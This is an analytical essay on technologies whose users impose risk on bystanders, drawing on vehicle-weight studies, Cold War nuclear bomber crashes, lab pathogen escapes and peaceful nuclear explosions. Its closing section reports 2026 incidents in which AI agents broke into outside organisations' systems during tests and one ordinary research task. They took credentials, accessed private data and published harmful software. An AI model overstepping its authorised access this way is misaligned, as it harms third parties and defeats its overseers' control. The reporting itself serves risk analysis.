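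The experiments are more useful for checking whether people care about bystanders at all. When people in Zurich made a single decision alone, 59% refused to give up the operation for 10 francs, so they valued each franc of the donation at more than 17 centimes of their own. Most participants therefore cared more than the user in the $100 example who values a bystander's dollar at only 12 cents and refuses at an accident probability of 0.5%.

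But the participants had just read about a leprosy patient and seen photographs, and they knew that taking the money would certainly cancel the operation. Users who impose a small risk on many strangers can more easily avoid thinking about the harm, so concern strong enough to protect one patient might do little to prevent a dangerous experiment.

Firms and states also make decisions differently from students who collect their pay in a sealed envelope. They have reputations to protect, and courts or voters may punish them. But a large organisation divides responsibility among many people, each of whom may feel as replaceable as one person among eight. Short experiments with individuals cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

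The experiments test an argument that people in power use, that someone else would do the same thing if they refused. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, who opposed a halt to arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, when he was British foreign secretary. He told Parliament that other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take over the business. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron, said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but added that this did not excuse him. Neither statement proves that the argument caused the decision, since people can also use it afterwards to justify what they did.

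No experiment described here combines competition with a risk to strangers, which is the largest gap. Players in the race endangered only themselves, and people who traded away a mouse or an operation were in no danger. The harm they did was also certain, whereas unsafe adoption usually involves a small chance of a large loss. A better test would use the same race but give only some participants a rival, and make a setback cancel a donation as well as the player's own earnings. Comparing the two groups would show how much more risk people impose on others to beat a rival.

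## Measurements from traffic: heavier cars

Buying a car combines competition with a risk to strangers, which none of the experiments did. Monfort explains in *Vehicle size and weight* that when a heavy vehicle hits a light one, it pushes the lighter one backward, which reduces the force on the people in the heavy vehicle and increases it on the people in the light one. A buyer who chooses a heavier car can therefore lower her own risk while raising someone else's. Collisions are common enough for researchers to measure both effects.

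### What an extra 1,000 pounds does

*Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2013) estimates that a collision is 40 to 50% more likely to kill someone in a vehicle if the other vehicle is 1,000 pounds heavier. Their 2011 working paper, whose figures differ somewhat from the published ones, explains the method. They took police reports of accidents in eight American states and used each vehicle's identification number to look up its weight. Somebody died in 0.19% of the 4.8 million vehicles that had collided with one other vehicle. Another 1,000 pounds on one vehicle raised the chance of a death in the other by 0.11 percentage points, which was 47% of the average in the smaller sample with complete records.

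Aggressive drivers might prefer heavy vehicles and have deadlier crashes whatever they drove, so Anderson and Auffhammer estimated the effect of weight in three ways. Their main estimate adjusts for the place, time, weather and type of road, and for the drivers' age, sex and use of seat belts. They also compared heavier and lighter versions of the same model, since a redesign often changes a car's weight but probably not the kind of person who buys it, and found an increase of 58%. Lastly, they compared vehicles of the same weight carrying different numbers of people, since each extra passenger adds about 164 pounds, and found an increase of 46%. People may drive differently with passengers, but that alone would be unlikely to produce almost the same result as the main estimate.

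They also checked collisions between vehicles of nearly equal weight. If aggressive drivers explained the whole effect, adding 1,000 pounds to both vehicles should have raised the risk of death by about 94%. The estimated risk instead fell by 2%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

So weight protects a vehicle's occupants only if the other vehicle is lighter, which makes the protection almost purely a relative gain, in the terms used for competition. In the working paper, an extra 1,000 pounds lowered the risk to a vehicle's own occupants by about 0.10 percentage points, almost as much as it raised the risk to the people in the other vehicle.

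### The cost to other people

Anderson and Auffhammer's working paper puts a vehicle's chance of colliding with another at 3.65% a year and values a life at $5.8 million. On those figures, an extra 1,000 pounds of weight gives a vehicle's owner about $212 worth of protection a year and costs other people about $233. If an owner who wants the weight only for protection spends $150 a year on it, through fuel and a higher purchase price, she gains $62 and other people lose $233, a net loss of $171. If every buyer does the same, the protection cancels out and each still spends the $150.

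In ACCESS Magazine, Anderson and Auffhammer estimate that the average vehicle's weight above 1,850 pounds, the weight of the lightest practical car, costs people in other vehicles $79 billion a year. Including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and larger pile-ups raises the total to $136 billion, which is $586 per vehicle or $0.97 per gallon of petrol. The 2011 working paper put the cost to people in other vehicles at $93 billion and the total at $151 billion, or $1.08 per gallon.

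The $136 billion total leaves out the protection that heavier cars give their owners, so it does not measure what society would save with lighter cars. The working paper's version also includes $49.4 billion for all pedestrian and motorcyclist deaths in crashes with cars or light trucks, however light the vehicle. Anderson and Auffhammer expect that a lighter fleet might change the number of deaths very little. They think most of the waste is the money spent on building and running bigger vehicles.

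These estimates may be too low because they start from collisions that have already happened, and heavier vehicles also seem to collide more often. This may be because they take longer to stop, because their drivers feel safer and take more risks, or because careless people buy them.

### How the choice becomes a race

Light trucks, meaning pickups, sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and vans, made up 21% of American vehicles in 1980 and 37% in 1998. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White 2002) estimated that replacing cars with light trucks caused 2.5 crashes that killed car occupants, pedestrians or cyclists for every fatal crash it prevented among truck occupants. The published article (White 2004) estimated 34 to 93 additional deaths a year for each million trucks that replaced cars. This trade-off is worse than the nearly even one for weight alone, probably because trucks are also taller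 and stiffer. Anderson and Auffhammer found that a light truck endangers the people it hits more than a car of the same weight does, but gives its own occupants little or no extra protection.

White also gives an invented example in which the danger rises and then falls as heavy vehicles spread. A town has ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if one of each collides. The yearly total is $150 when every vehicle is light, rises to $190 when 40% are heavy, and falls to $100 when all of them are. Drivers would then be safer once everyone had switched to a heavy vehicle. But that depends on two heavy vehicles being safer in a collision than two light ones, and Anderson and Auffhammer did not find that they were.

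A heavy car can also protect its owner more when other people's cars are heavy. In the working paper, extra weight in one vehicle raises the risk in the other by a similar percentage, whatever the other weighs. If the vehicles around a buyer gain 1,000 pounds, her risk in a collision rises by 47%, and each pound she adds to her own car then removes 47% more risk than before. This gives buyers a reason to choose heavier cars when others do, but it does not show that they act on it.

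Li's *Traffic safety and vehicle choice* (2012) attributes 12% of the new light trucks sold in 2006 to the arms race. It estimates that a light truck imposes $2,444 more accident risk on other people over its lifetime than a car does. According to Li's summary in Resources magazine, *Vehicular brinksmanship*, if buyers had paid that amount as a tax, sales of light trucks would have fallen by 12.3% and sales of cars would have risen by 8.8%. The country would have avoided the equivalent of 204 deaths, or 0.5%, counting 20 incapacitating injuries as one death. The tax calculation measures how many people bought trucks because they did not pay for the harm, rather than because their neighbours had bought them.

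Duong and Scott's *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race* (2025), a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, finds "very limited evidence" that this feedback exists in practice. American crash ratings ignore weight, because the test car hits a fixed barrier. Duong and Scott examine a hypothetical source of the feedback by asking what would happen if a car earned a better rating for being heavier than the average vehicle on the road.

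They first estimate from Texas sales that a top safety award raises a model's sales by 11%. They then use crash records to work out how much extra weight would improve safety by as much as an award does. With ratings of this kind, buyers would choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds the average vehicle gained. An initial increase of 100 pounds would therefore level off at about 108 pounds as buyers reacted to one another.

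Even this modest figure is uncertain. Duong and Scott estimate that an award is associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the risk of death per crash, which is more than the average risk in their data, 0.11%. If the true fall is smaller, weight would count for more in the new ratings and buyers would respond more strongly.

### Whether newer trucks are safer for others

SUVs used to ride over the bonnets of the cars they hit, because their energy-absorbing structures sat too high to meet a car's. In 1989–92, an SUV was 132% more likely than a car to kill the driver of a car it collided with, according to *Trends in aggressivity and driver risk for cars, SUVs, and pickups*. That figure fell to 59% in 2009–12 and 28% in 2013–16, and Monfort reports no extra risk in 2017–22.

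The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), attributes most of the recent progress to design changes. From 2009, carmakers lowered the relevant structures in SUVs and pickups under a voluntary agreement that IIHS had helped arrange. They also strengthened cars and added side airbags. Pickups still killed the drivers of other cars at 1.9 times the rate that cars did, down from 2.5 times in 2011–16, and they got heavier over this period.

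The same study estimated the effect of adding 500 pounds to different vehicles. It covers crashes between two vehicles that were one to four years old, and measures driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year:

| Vehicle gaining 500 pounds | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | At most 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
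| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | At most 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | At most 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | At most 1 fewer | 7 more |

This differs from the even exchange that Anderson and Auffhammer found. Extra weight in a small car mostly protects its driver, while extra weight in a large pickup mostly endangers other people. The newer vehicles may explain part of the difference, since the average vehicle in the 2011 working paper was a 1992 model. In Texas crashes involving models from 2015 to 2019, Duong and Scott found that an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of death by 31%, compared with 47% in the working paper. But the IIHS rates also depend on how far and how fast people drive, a problem that comparing collisions largely avoids.

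If IIHS is right, someone who picks a 5,500-pound truck over a 4,500-pound one for safety is paying for protection she does not get, and her mistake endangers other people. Telling buyers this might reduce the harm, but it could also encourage owners of very small cars to buy something heavier, as Duong and Scott fear.

However, the 4,000-pound limit may change. It is significant to IIHS only because it was the average weight in the study. Vehicles heavier than average already have the advantage in most collisions because they mostly collide with lighter ones. The average new vehicle weighed a record 4,371 pounds in 2023, according to government figures in WardsAuto. As such vehicles replace older ones, drivers will probably need heavier vehicles to have the same advantage.

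### People on foot

This progress does not necessarily help pedestrians, who have no crumple zone for a truck's structures to meet. Monfort explains that a tall front end hits a person in the torso or head instead of the legs. It is also more likely to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path than up onto the bonnet. The motoring site MotorBiscuit quotes an IIHS finding that vehicles with bonnets over 40 inches high are 45% more likely to cause deaths than those with lower bonnets.

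A driver who worries about other people's trucks can buy a heavier or stronger car. Pedestrians are bystanders in the full sense because they can't protect themselves this way. Even if a race toward heavier cars left drivers no worse off, it could still make the streets more dangerous for everyone else.

### Why drivers do not pay

In most American states, drivers owe damages only if they drove negligently. Li notes that the standard of care is the same for a truck as for a car. A careful driver therefore owes nothing extra for choosing a three-ton pickup. Other states require or allow no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays and victims have limited rights to sue.

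Even a driver who loses in court can rarely pay for a death. The 2011 working paper reports that only 7% of American families were worth more than $1 million in 2001. When it was written, 44 states required $25,000 or less of liability cover per injured person, and two required none. With limits this low, insurers have little reason to charge more for heavier cars. By the paper's figures, an extra 1,000 pounds causes one additional fatal collision in about 25,000 years of driving. An insurer providing $25,000 of cover should therefore add only about $1 a year to the premium, although the expected loss to other people is $233 a year.

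Insurers as a group have more reason to care, since they pay claims on both sides of a collision. This may help explain why IIHS, which insurance associations founded, worked for a common front-end design that individual buyers had no reason to ask for.

Anderson and Auffhammer would prefer to charge drivers by the mile, with a higher rate for heavier vehicles. They regard a petrol tax as a good substitute because heavier vehicles burn more fuel. For 96% of models, the two charges would differ by less than two cents a mile, according to ACCESS Magazine. But they calculated this for vehicles that ran on petrol. Owners of electric vehicles would pay no petrol tax, even though, as IIHS notes in *As heavy EVs proliferate, their weight may be a drag on safety*, many current models weigh more than 6,000 pounds and the electric GMC Hummer weighs 9,500.

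A charge on every pound may also be the wrong design if weight in small cars is mostly beneficial. Anderson and Auffhammer expect that taking 1,000 pounds off every vehicle would not increase deaths. But Monfort cites a government study's estimate that taking just 100 pounds off every vehicle would raise deaths in crashes involving the lighter cars by 1.6%. Taking weight off only the heaviest vehicles would not increase deaths. A tax that started at around the average weight would fit both findings.

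### Which of the conditions hold

Li's tax calculation comes close to a direct count of unsafe adoption. Someone who would still buy a light truck if charged $2,444 for the harm to others must value it at least that much more than a car. In 2006 that was true of about seven buyers in eight. The benefit to users is clearly large, but for the remaining one in eight it was smaller than the harm to others. That share would be larger if Li underestimated the harm, or if buyers overestimated how well their trucks protected them.

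The data also show that drivers of heavy vehicles face little risk themselves, so weight weakens the deterrent that Garfinkel relies on. Among 2023 models, very large pickups had 24 deaths per million registration years among their own drivers (the average was 37) and 110 among drivers of other vehicles (the average was 53), according to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026). Minicars had 158 among their own drivers and 55 among others. IIHS did not adjust these rates for speed or mileage, and some heavy luxury SUVs were among the safest vehicles for everybody, so drivers' habits and incomes account for some of the differences.

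Safety improves at different speeds for different dangers. Carmakers took roughly 30 years to eliminate the extra risk that SUVs posed to car drivers, and pickups still pose extra risk. Carmakers could fix the mismatched structures without removing anything buyers wanted, but weight and height are harder to change because many buyers want them.

The evidence that drivers compete by buying heavier vehicles is weaker. Among lighter vehicles, one driver's protection comes at least partly at another's expense, so drivers have an incentive to compete. But nobody has shown how many people buy heavy vehicles because others did, and Li's figures suggest that most truck buyers had other reasons.

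### What traffic cannot show about rare disasters

Someone died in about 9,000 of the 4.8 million vehicles in Anderson and Auffhammer's sample. If such deaths were a thousand times rarer, the sample would include about nine of these vehicles, far too few to estimate the effect of weight.

The harm in traffic also has limits that a catastrophe would not have. Drivers of very large pickups kill between four and five other drivers for each of their own who dies, compared with a million people per worker for the laboratory virus. And carmakers can still correct a design after it causes a crash. Even so, SUVs were already killing car drivers at more than twice the normal rate in 1989–92, and carmakers did not begin the agreed redesign until 2009.

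## Case histories: nuclear bombers, pathogen laboratories and peaceful nuclear explosions

Most case histories are about disasters, so they can make ordinary conditions look like causes. Suppose ten organisations run the same risk with the same weak oversight, and one of them has an accident. Someone who studies only that one will find weak oversight and may blame it, although the other nine had it too.

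Accident histories also leave out dangerous technologies that people rejected before use, so they cannot show why people reject them. This section therefore includes the American attempt to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear explosives, alongside the bombers and the laboratories. The government tested the idea for more than a decade, and no company adopted it. Comparing the three cases can show which of Garfinkel's four conditions differed between them.

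### Armed bombers in the air

In the late 1950s American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. Strategic Air Command, the part of the US Air Force that flew them, kept a share of the bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, according to its official history (Strategic Air Command, 1991). It also kept a few in the air around the clock with nuclear bombs on board. In a 1959 test, one wing kept five B-52s aloft for four months, with each crew flying for 24 hours and ten tankers refuelling the bombers. By 1961 the command had flown more than 6,000 of these missions, but Washington let it describe them publicly only as "airborne indoctrination training".

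The main phase, Operation Chrome Dome, lasted from 1961 to January 1968. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), as many as 12 armed bombers were aloft at once, and the command flew up to 75 missions a day during the Cuban missile crisis. One bomber circled over Thule, an American base in Greenland with a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If an attack knocked out the radar, the crew would report it. Presumably they could also report that the base was intact, so this flight may have reduced the risk of mistaking a broken communications cable for an attack.

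General Thomas Power, who ran the command, wanted the flights to impress the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, which sounds like seeking an advantage over a rival. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961, thought that both countries should be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, because neither would then gain by attacking first. If he was right, the flights may have made the Soviet Union safer too.

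### Five crashes

Five bombers crashed during Chrome Dome, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In January 1961, a B-52's wing failed over North Carolina and two bombs fell. One came closer to detonating than the other, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). A bomb fragment containing uranium sank into farmland. The Air Force dug for weeks without recovering it, then bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there. It then strengthened the B-52's structure. Another bomber ran short of fuel and crashed in California in March 1961, and a third broke up in a blizzard over Maryland in 1964.

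On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, killing seven of the eleven crew on the two aircraft. Three of the bomber's four nuclear bombs fell on land, and the ordinary explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The Air Force shipped 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. The Navy needed 11 weeks to recover the fourth bomb from the sea.

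The last crash happened on 21 January 1968, after the crew of the bomber watching Thule put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source and the cushions caught fire. The crew bailed out, and six of the seven survived. The aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off. There was no nuclear explosion, but the bombs had held more than 13 pounds of plutonium. About 700 people helped clean up, in temperatures averaging minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit.

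If the Air Force had flown 12 day-long missions every day for seven years, it would have flown about 31,000 missions and had one crash for every 6,000 or so. It usually had fewer than 12 bombers in the air, so the true crash rate was probably higher. The last two crashes came after it had cut the number in the air to four. Five crashes are too few to measure a trend, but there is no sign in them that the flights were becoming safer.

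A crash had also become more dangerous to people on the ground. The nuclear material in early bombs came in a separate capsule, which crews often kept out of the bomb until they needed it. The bombs of the 1960s had the material built in, surrounded by high explosive. The National Security Archive notes that an accident with one of these bombs could spread deadly plutonium even without a nuclear explosion.

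Strategic Air Command's account of its own safety should be read with some caution. It says its alert operations ran "without incident" until Palomares, which leaves out the three earlier crashes. It may not have classed them all as alert operations, since the Maryland bomber was on its way home. It also says a team removed the four weapons and "all possible traces" of radioactive material from Thule, but searchers never found a uranium part from one of the bombs, according to *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted.

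### Why the flights ended

Strategic Air Command says that the accidents at Palomares and Thule contributed to the end of airborne alert but were not enough on their own to cause it. It adds that the flights had become too expensive, and that missiles able to survive an attack had freed the bombers for more urgent work, which in 1968 mostly meant the war in Vietnam. Unredacted gives Thule a larger role, saying that senior Defense Department officials had been trying to end the flights for several years and that the accident gave them the opportunity.

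Both accounts can be true, because one explains why the flights had become dispensable and the other explains when they stopped. In April 1964 the number of long-range missiles on alert caught up with the number of bombers on ground alert. Missiles cost much less to operate, and more than 90% of the newer ones were ready at any time. By January 1966, before either of the famous accidents, the Air Force had cut the airborne force from as many as 12 bombers to four. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the cut to missiles and better early warning.

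Four bombers kept flying with nuclear weapons for two years after the Palomares crash. Kristensen reports in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed* that the command ordered the bombs off its airborne aircraft the day after the Thule crash, though some flights continued without them. Missiles do not explain the timing of this change.

How much cost contributed is the hardest to judge. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara proposed saving $100–200 million in fiscal year 1968, partly by employing fewer crews and keeping fewer bombers on alert. He was therefore looking for savings, but the figure covers the whole bomber force and doesn't show what the airborne flights cost.

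Missiles reduced the benefit of each flight, while accidents increased its drawbacks for the United States. After Palomares, Spain stopped allowing nuclear flights over its territory. After Thule, Denmark insisted that the Americans consult it before flying nuclear weapons over Greenland or storing them there. The two crashes of 1961 had not stopped the programme, probably because the United States still had few missiles to rely on instead. An accident may persuade a user to give up a dangerous practice mainly when a substitute is ready.

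Garfinkel expected external risks to shrink because people make technologies safer. The risk from airborne bombers, however, ended because the Air Force stopped flying them with nuclear bombs aboard, and the missiles that replaced those flights had their own dangers.

### What Denmark had agreed to

The forum member who replied to Garfinkel used Thule to show how helpless outsiders can be. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had declared a nuclear-free zone, and the member said the United States simply violated it. Declassified records show that the Danish government was more involved than the member suggested.

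In November 1957 the American ambassador asked Denmark's prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether he wanted to know before the United States stored nuclear weapons at Thule. According to the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, a secret note from January 1968, Hansen wrote back that the Americans had not submitted a concrete plan or asked for his government's view, so he did not need to comment. He insisted that the exchange remain secret. Two weeks later he told a NATO meeting that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil.

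The Americans took his silence as permission. Kristensen reports that they kept four bombs at Thule for part of 1958, and 48 air-defence weapons there from December 1959 until 1965.

Hansen's reply concerned storage. For flights, the United States relied on a 1951 defence agreement that does not specifically mention nuclear weapons. The United States did not tell the Danish government about the armed patrols, although Danish officials knew that B-52s often crossed Greenland and that some armed B-52s had made emergency landings. In early 1964, soon after the Maryland crash, the senior Danish official for Greenland discussed with the ambassador what to say if a similar accident happened near Thule. The ambassador suggested saying that American activities there followed the defence agreement and Danish policy, and the official did not object.

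The accident came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. Prime Minister Krag said publicly that there could be no flights carrying nuclear weapons over Greenland. As the State Department's *Editorial Note* explains, American officials had understood Danish policy very differently, and the two governments spent four months negotiating a new agreement. The head of the Danish armed forces privately agreed with the Americans, telling their embassy that Denmark had never meant to prohibit overflights.

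In 1995 the Danish government concluded that Hansen had given the United States a tacit go-ahead and that the Americans had acted in good faith. A larger study in 1997, which the government commissioned from the Danish Institute of International Affairs, found that Danish governments in the 1960s had secretly accepted nuclear weapons while publicly banning them.

The claim that the United States simply violated Danish policy is therefore wrong, at least on storage, because the Danish government consented to it. The evidence that the government consented to the flights is weaker. The claim is closer to the truth for the public, because Danes and Greenlanders could not agree to something their government was hiding from them. They were still bystanders, except to the extent that the American deterrent also protected them.

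Denmark also had more influence than the replier suggested. Within months of the crash, which made the issue public, Denmark obtained a right to prior consultation. Its leaders might have obtained something similar in 1957, but Hansen preferred not to ask for it.

### Why weapons meet the conditions so well

Garfinkel argues that weapons of mass destruction can meet all four conditions, and starts with their benefit. They may deter or prevent an invasion, so a state's own risk can be large in absolute terms but small compared with what it hopes to gain.

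The third condition follows from the weapon's purpose. A device designed to kill huge numbers of people quickly can do so in the wrong circumstances, and most of the victims will be outsiders because it was built to harm outsiders.

On the fourth, Garfinkel argues that safety conflicts with readiness. A government that makes its weapons easier to use at short notice also makes them easier to use by mistake. Airborne alert involved a similar trade-off for ordinary accidents, since keeping bombs in the air ready for use also exposed them to plane crashes. In 1986 Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, found that the United States could not claim "in an absolute sense" to take every action to ensure the safety of combat-ready weapons.

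None of this proves that nuclear weapons do more harm than good. Garfinkel notes that the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from their accidental use is not very high. If they greatly reduce the risk of war between great powers, and if one gives little weight to the distant future, he considers it possible, though perhaps unlikely, that they benefit the world on balance. Airborne alert shows that a state will impose nuclear accident risks on outsiders. But nobody can say how much deterrence one flight added, so the case doesn't show that the flights did more harm than good.

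### Two laboratory accidents in Britain

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She died the following month, and nobody is known to have died of the disease since. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter, which reported in 1980, concluded that the virus had come from that laboratory and had most likely been carried upstairs by air moving through a service duct.

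That route remains disputed, though the origin of the virus is much less doubtful. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university, but the court acquitted it in 1979 after experts doubted that the virus had travelled through the duct.

Vaccination protected the laboratory's staff but did nothing for people upstairs such as Parker, who had last been vaccinated 12 years earlier. The staff did not escape harm, however, because the laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, took his own life while Parker was dying. Parker's mother also caught the disease and survived.

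Britain introduced regulations in 1981 that required laboratories to notify the Health and Safety Executive of work with the most dangerous pathogens. The World Health Organization had already been persuading laboratories to give up their smallpox stocks, and the Birmingham laboratory was due to stop its work at the end of 1978. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories in the world officially kept the virus, one American and one Soviet. Much of the improvement in safety therefore came from having fewer laboratories with the virus.

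The second accident harmed animals and farmers. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a Surrey farm a few miles from Pirbright, where the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health shared a site with the vaccine maker Merial. The disease hardly ever affects people, so the laboratory staff ran almost no risk from their own work, but a single outbreak can halt a country's meat exports.

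HSE's final report that September concluded that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from old and damaged drains, and that vehicles had then probably carried contaminated soil off the site. HSE could not establish for certain which organisation the virus had come from. The organisations involved had discussed the drains for years without agreeing who should pay for repairs.

Iain Anderson's 2008 review for the government put the cost of the outbreak at £47 million for the government and £100 million for the livestock industry. Farmers whose animals never caught the disease still lost money, because the government stopped them from moving livestock. Some sued, but the High Court rejected their claims in 2009 because English law does not generally allow people to recover purely financial losses of this kind. Liability law can therefore fail to compensate victims even when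 they know whom to sue and the defendant can pay.

Pirbright may not be a case of unsafe adoption, since research and vaccines against the disease also benefit farmers. The bad decision was to keep using the drains. At a hypothetical cost of £1 million, repairs would have been worthwhile for society if they reduced the chance of such an outbreak by more than 0.7 percentage points. Each organisation had much less reason to pay for them, because other people would bear most of the losses.

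The agriculture ministry had been both inspecting the site and funding research there. After a review by Bill Callaghan recommended a single independent regulator, the government moved responsibility for inspecting such laboratories to HSE. This removed a conflict of interest but came nearly 30 years after the Birmingham outbreak showed that a virus could escape from a British laboratory and harm people not involved in the work.

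### The nuclear explosives nobody bought

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, started the Plowshare programme in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. It carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The 1962 Sedan test, equivalent to 104,000 tons of TNT, showed that the explosives could move earth. It left a crater in the Nevada desert about 1,280 feet across and 320 feet deep.

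The Commission's first large proposal for digging with nuclear explosives was a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska. Few businesses wanted a port there. The Inupiat people who lived nearby objected, and biologists warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. The Commission shelved the plan in 1962.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country where it takes place. This was a serious obstacle to the programme's most ambitious idea, a new canal across Central America. In 1970 a presidential commission that had studied the canal advised against relying on nuclear excavation, because nobody had shown that it would work.

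The treaty did not stop companies from using nuclear explosives deep underground to break up rock and release natural gas. The Commission and its industrial partners tried this in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973. The first two explosions increased the flow of gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and no utility sold it to the public. In the third test, the engineers fired three explosives in one well to create a single tall zone of broken rock, but the zones around each explosive did not connect as they had hoped. By one estimate, selling all the gas the wells could produce over 25 years would have recovered only 15 to 40% of the roughly $82 million spent on the projects.

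Radioactive contamination deterred gas companies in a way that a bomber crash did not deter the Air Force. The radioactivity that worried bystanders also made the gas hard to sell, so a company could not benefit from the technology while leaving the danger to others.

Public opposition probably mattered less to the gas projects than to the Alaskan harbour. Colorado's voters gave themselves a veto over nuclear explosions in November 1974, 18 months after the last test, which had already disappointed its backers. But protesters had gone to court over the 1969 test, so companies' reluctance could reflect both the poor results and an expectation of years of further trouble.

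It is still debatable how much each of these causes mattered. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed Plowshare, had opposed the test ban treaty partly because it would hold the programme back. His objection was reasonable for canals but weak for gas. The Soviet Union had signed the same treaty and still set off more than 100 explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, using them to study the Earth's crust, create underground storage and put out burning gas wells. This was probably partly because some uses were worthwhile and partly because Soviet planners tolerated poor returns and contamination that American companies and voters would not.

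### The three cases compared

| Condition | Nuclear bombers | Pathogen laboratories | Peaceful nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | Very large at first, then smaller as missiles took over | Research and vaccines, which also helped outsiders | Small or unproven |
| Own risk | Crews and aircraft, later access to allied territory | Low for vaccinated staff at Birmingham and almost none for staff at Pirbright | High for a company left with gas it could not sell |
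| External risk | Plutonium on the ground and a small chance of a nuclear explosion | An epidemic in people or livestock | Fallout from digging, less from deep explosions |
| Safety trend | No clear improvement before missiles replaced the flights | Better after each accident, but slowly | Less fallout from newer explosives, but not little enough |
| Outcome | Armed flights ended in 1968 | Work continued under stricter rules | No commercial use in the United States |

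All three technologies threatened bystanders, so external risk alone does not explain why Americans kept flying nuclear bombers but did not adopt nuclear explosions for gas wells. The clearest differences are in the first two rows of the table. The adoption calculation predicts this outcome, because the Air Force gained a great deal from its early flights relative to what it expected to lose, while a gas company could expect little profit and a contaminated product.

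However, we cannot separate the effect of the user's own incentives from that of outside restraint in this comparison. Plowshare had weak benefits, but it also faced a treaty and organised opponents who could find out where the next explosion would be. Secrecy, which the Danish government helped to maintain, protected the bombers from the same scrutiny.

Rivalry also mattered less in these cases than the race models might suggest. Competition with the Soviet Union clearly made airborne alert more valuable, but it did not save Plowshare, even though the Soviet Union had its own programme of peaceful nuclear explosions. Both British laboratories neglected the people outside without being in a race, at Pirbright because nobody had paid for work on the drains.

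## AI developers and users in 2025 and 2026

Garfinkel can most easily imagine unsafe AI making the world permanently worse if the systems resemble superweapons. He thinks the case is much harder to make for AI that many people use for ordinary purposes and that would do its harm gradually. An ordinary user gains far less from each use than a state gains from deterring an invasion, so a much smaller risk to herself should stop her.

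Some accidents in 2026 fell between these two. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running programs, without a person directing each step. In the best-known cases, the companies were testing how well their agents could attack computers. In these tests the agents, like weapons, were meant to attack, and outsiders suffered when the agents attacked the wrong targets.

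But one OpenAI agent did something similar on an ordinary job, researching Australian government spending on healthcare. On 18 June it gained access to a Medicare statistics service and then three other government systems, according to the Australian prime minister's account in UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. The statistics service holds only totals and is separate from the systems that store individual claims.

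An agent can therefore endanger outsiders even if nobody built or used it as a weapon. But Garfinkel's doubt was about lasting damage, and none of the damage the two companies have described looks permanent.

### Who was harmed and what it cost

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. One took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. In an update to its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used accounts on four other services.

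Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

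Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a developer that tests on this scale can expect accidents even if almost every run is harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found problems far more often in its own trials of OpenAI and Anthropic agents. According to UA.News, agents took real actions without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs, and some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set. The two figures count different things in different tests, and neither estimates how often agents cause accidents in ordinary use.

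By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these incidents may have been minor, but anyone judging the external risk by the first reports in July would have counted only a small fraction of the organisations affected.

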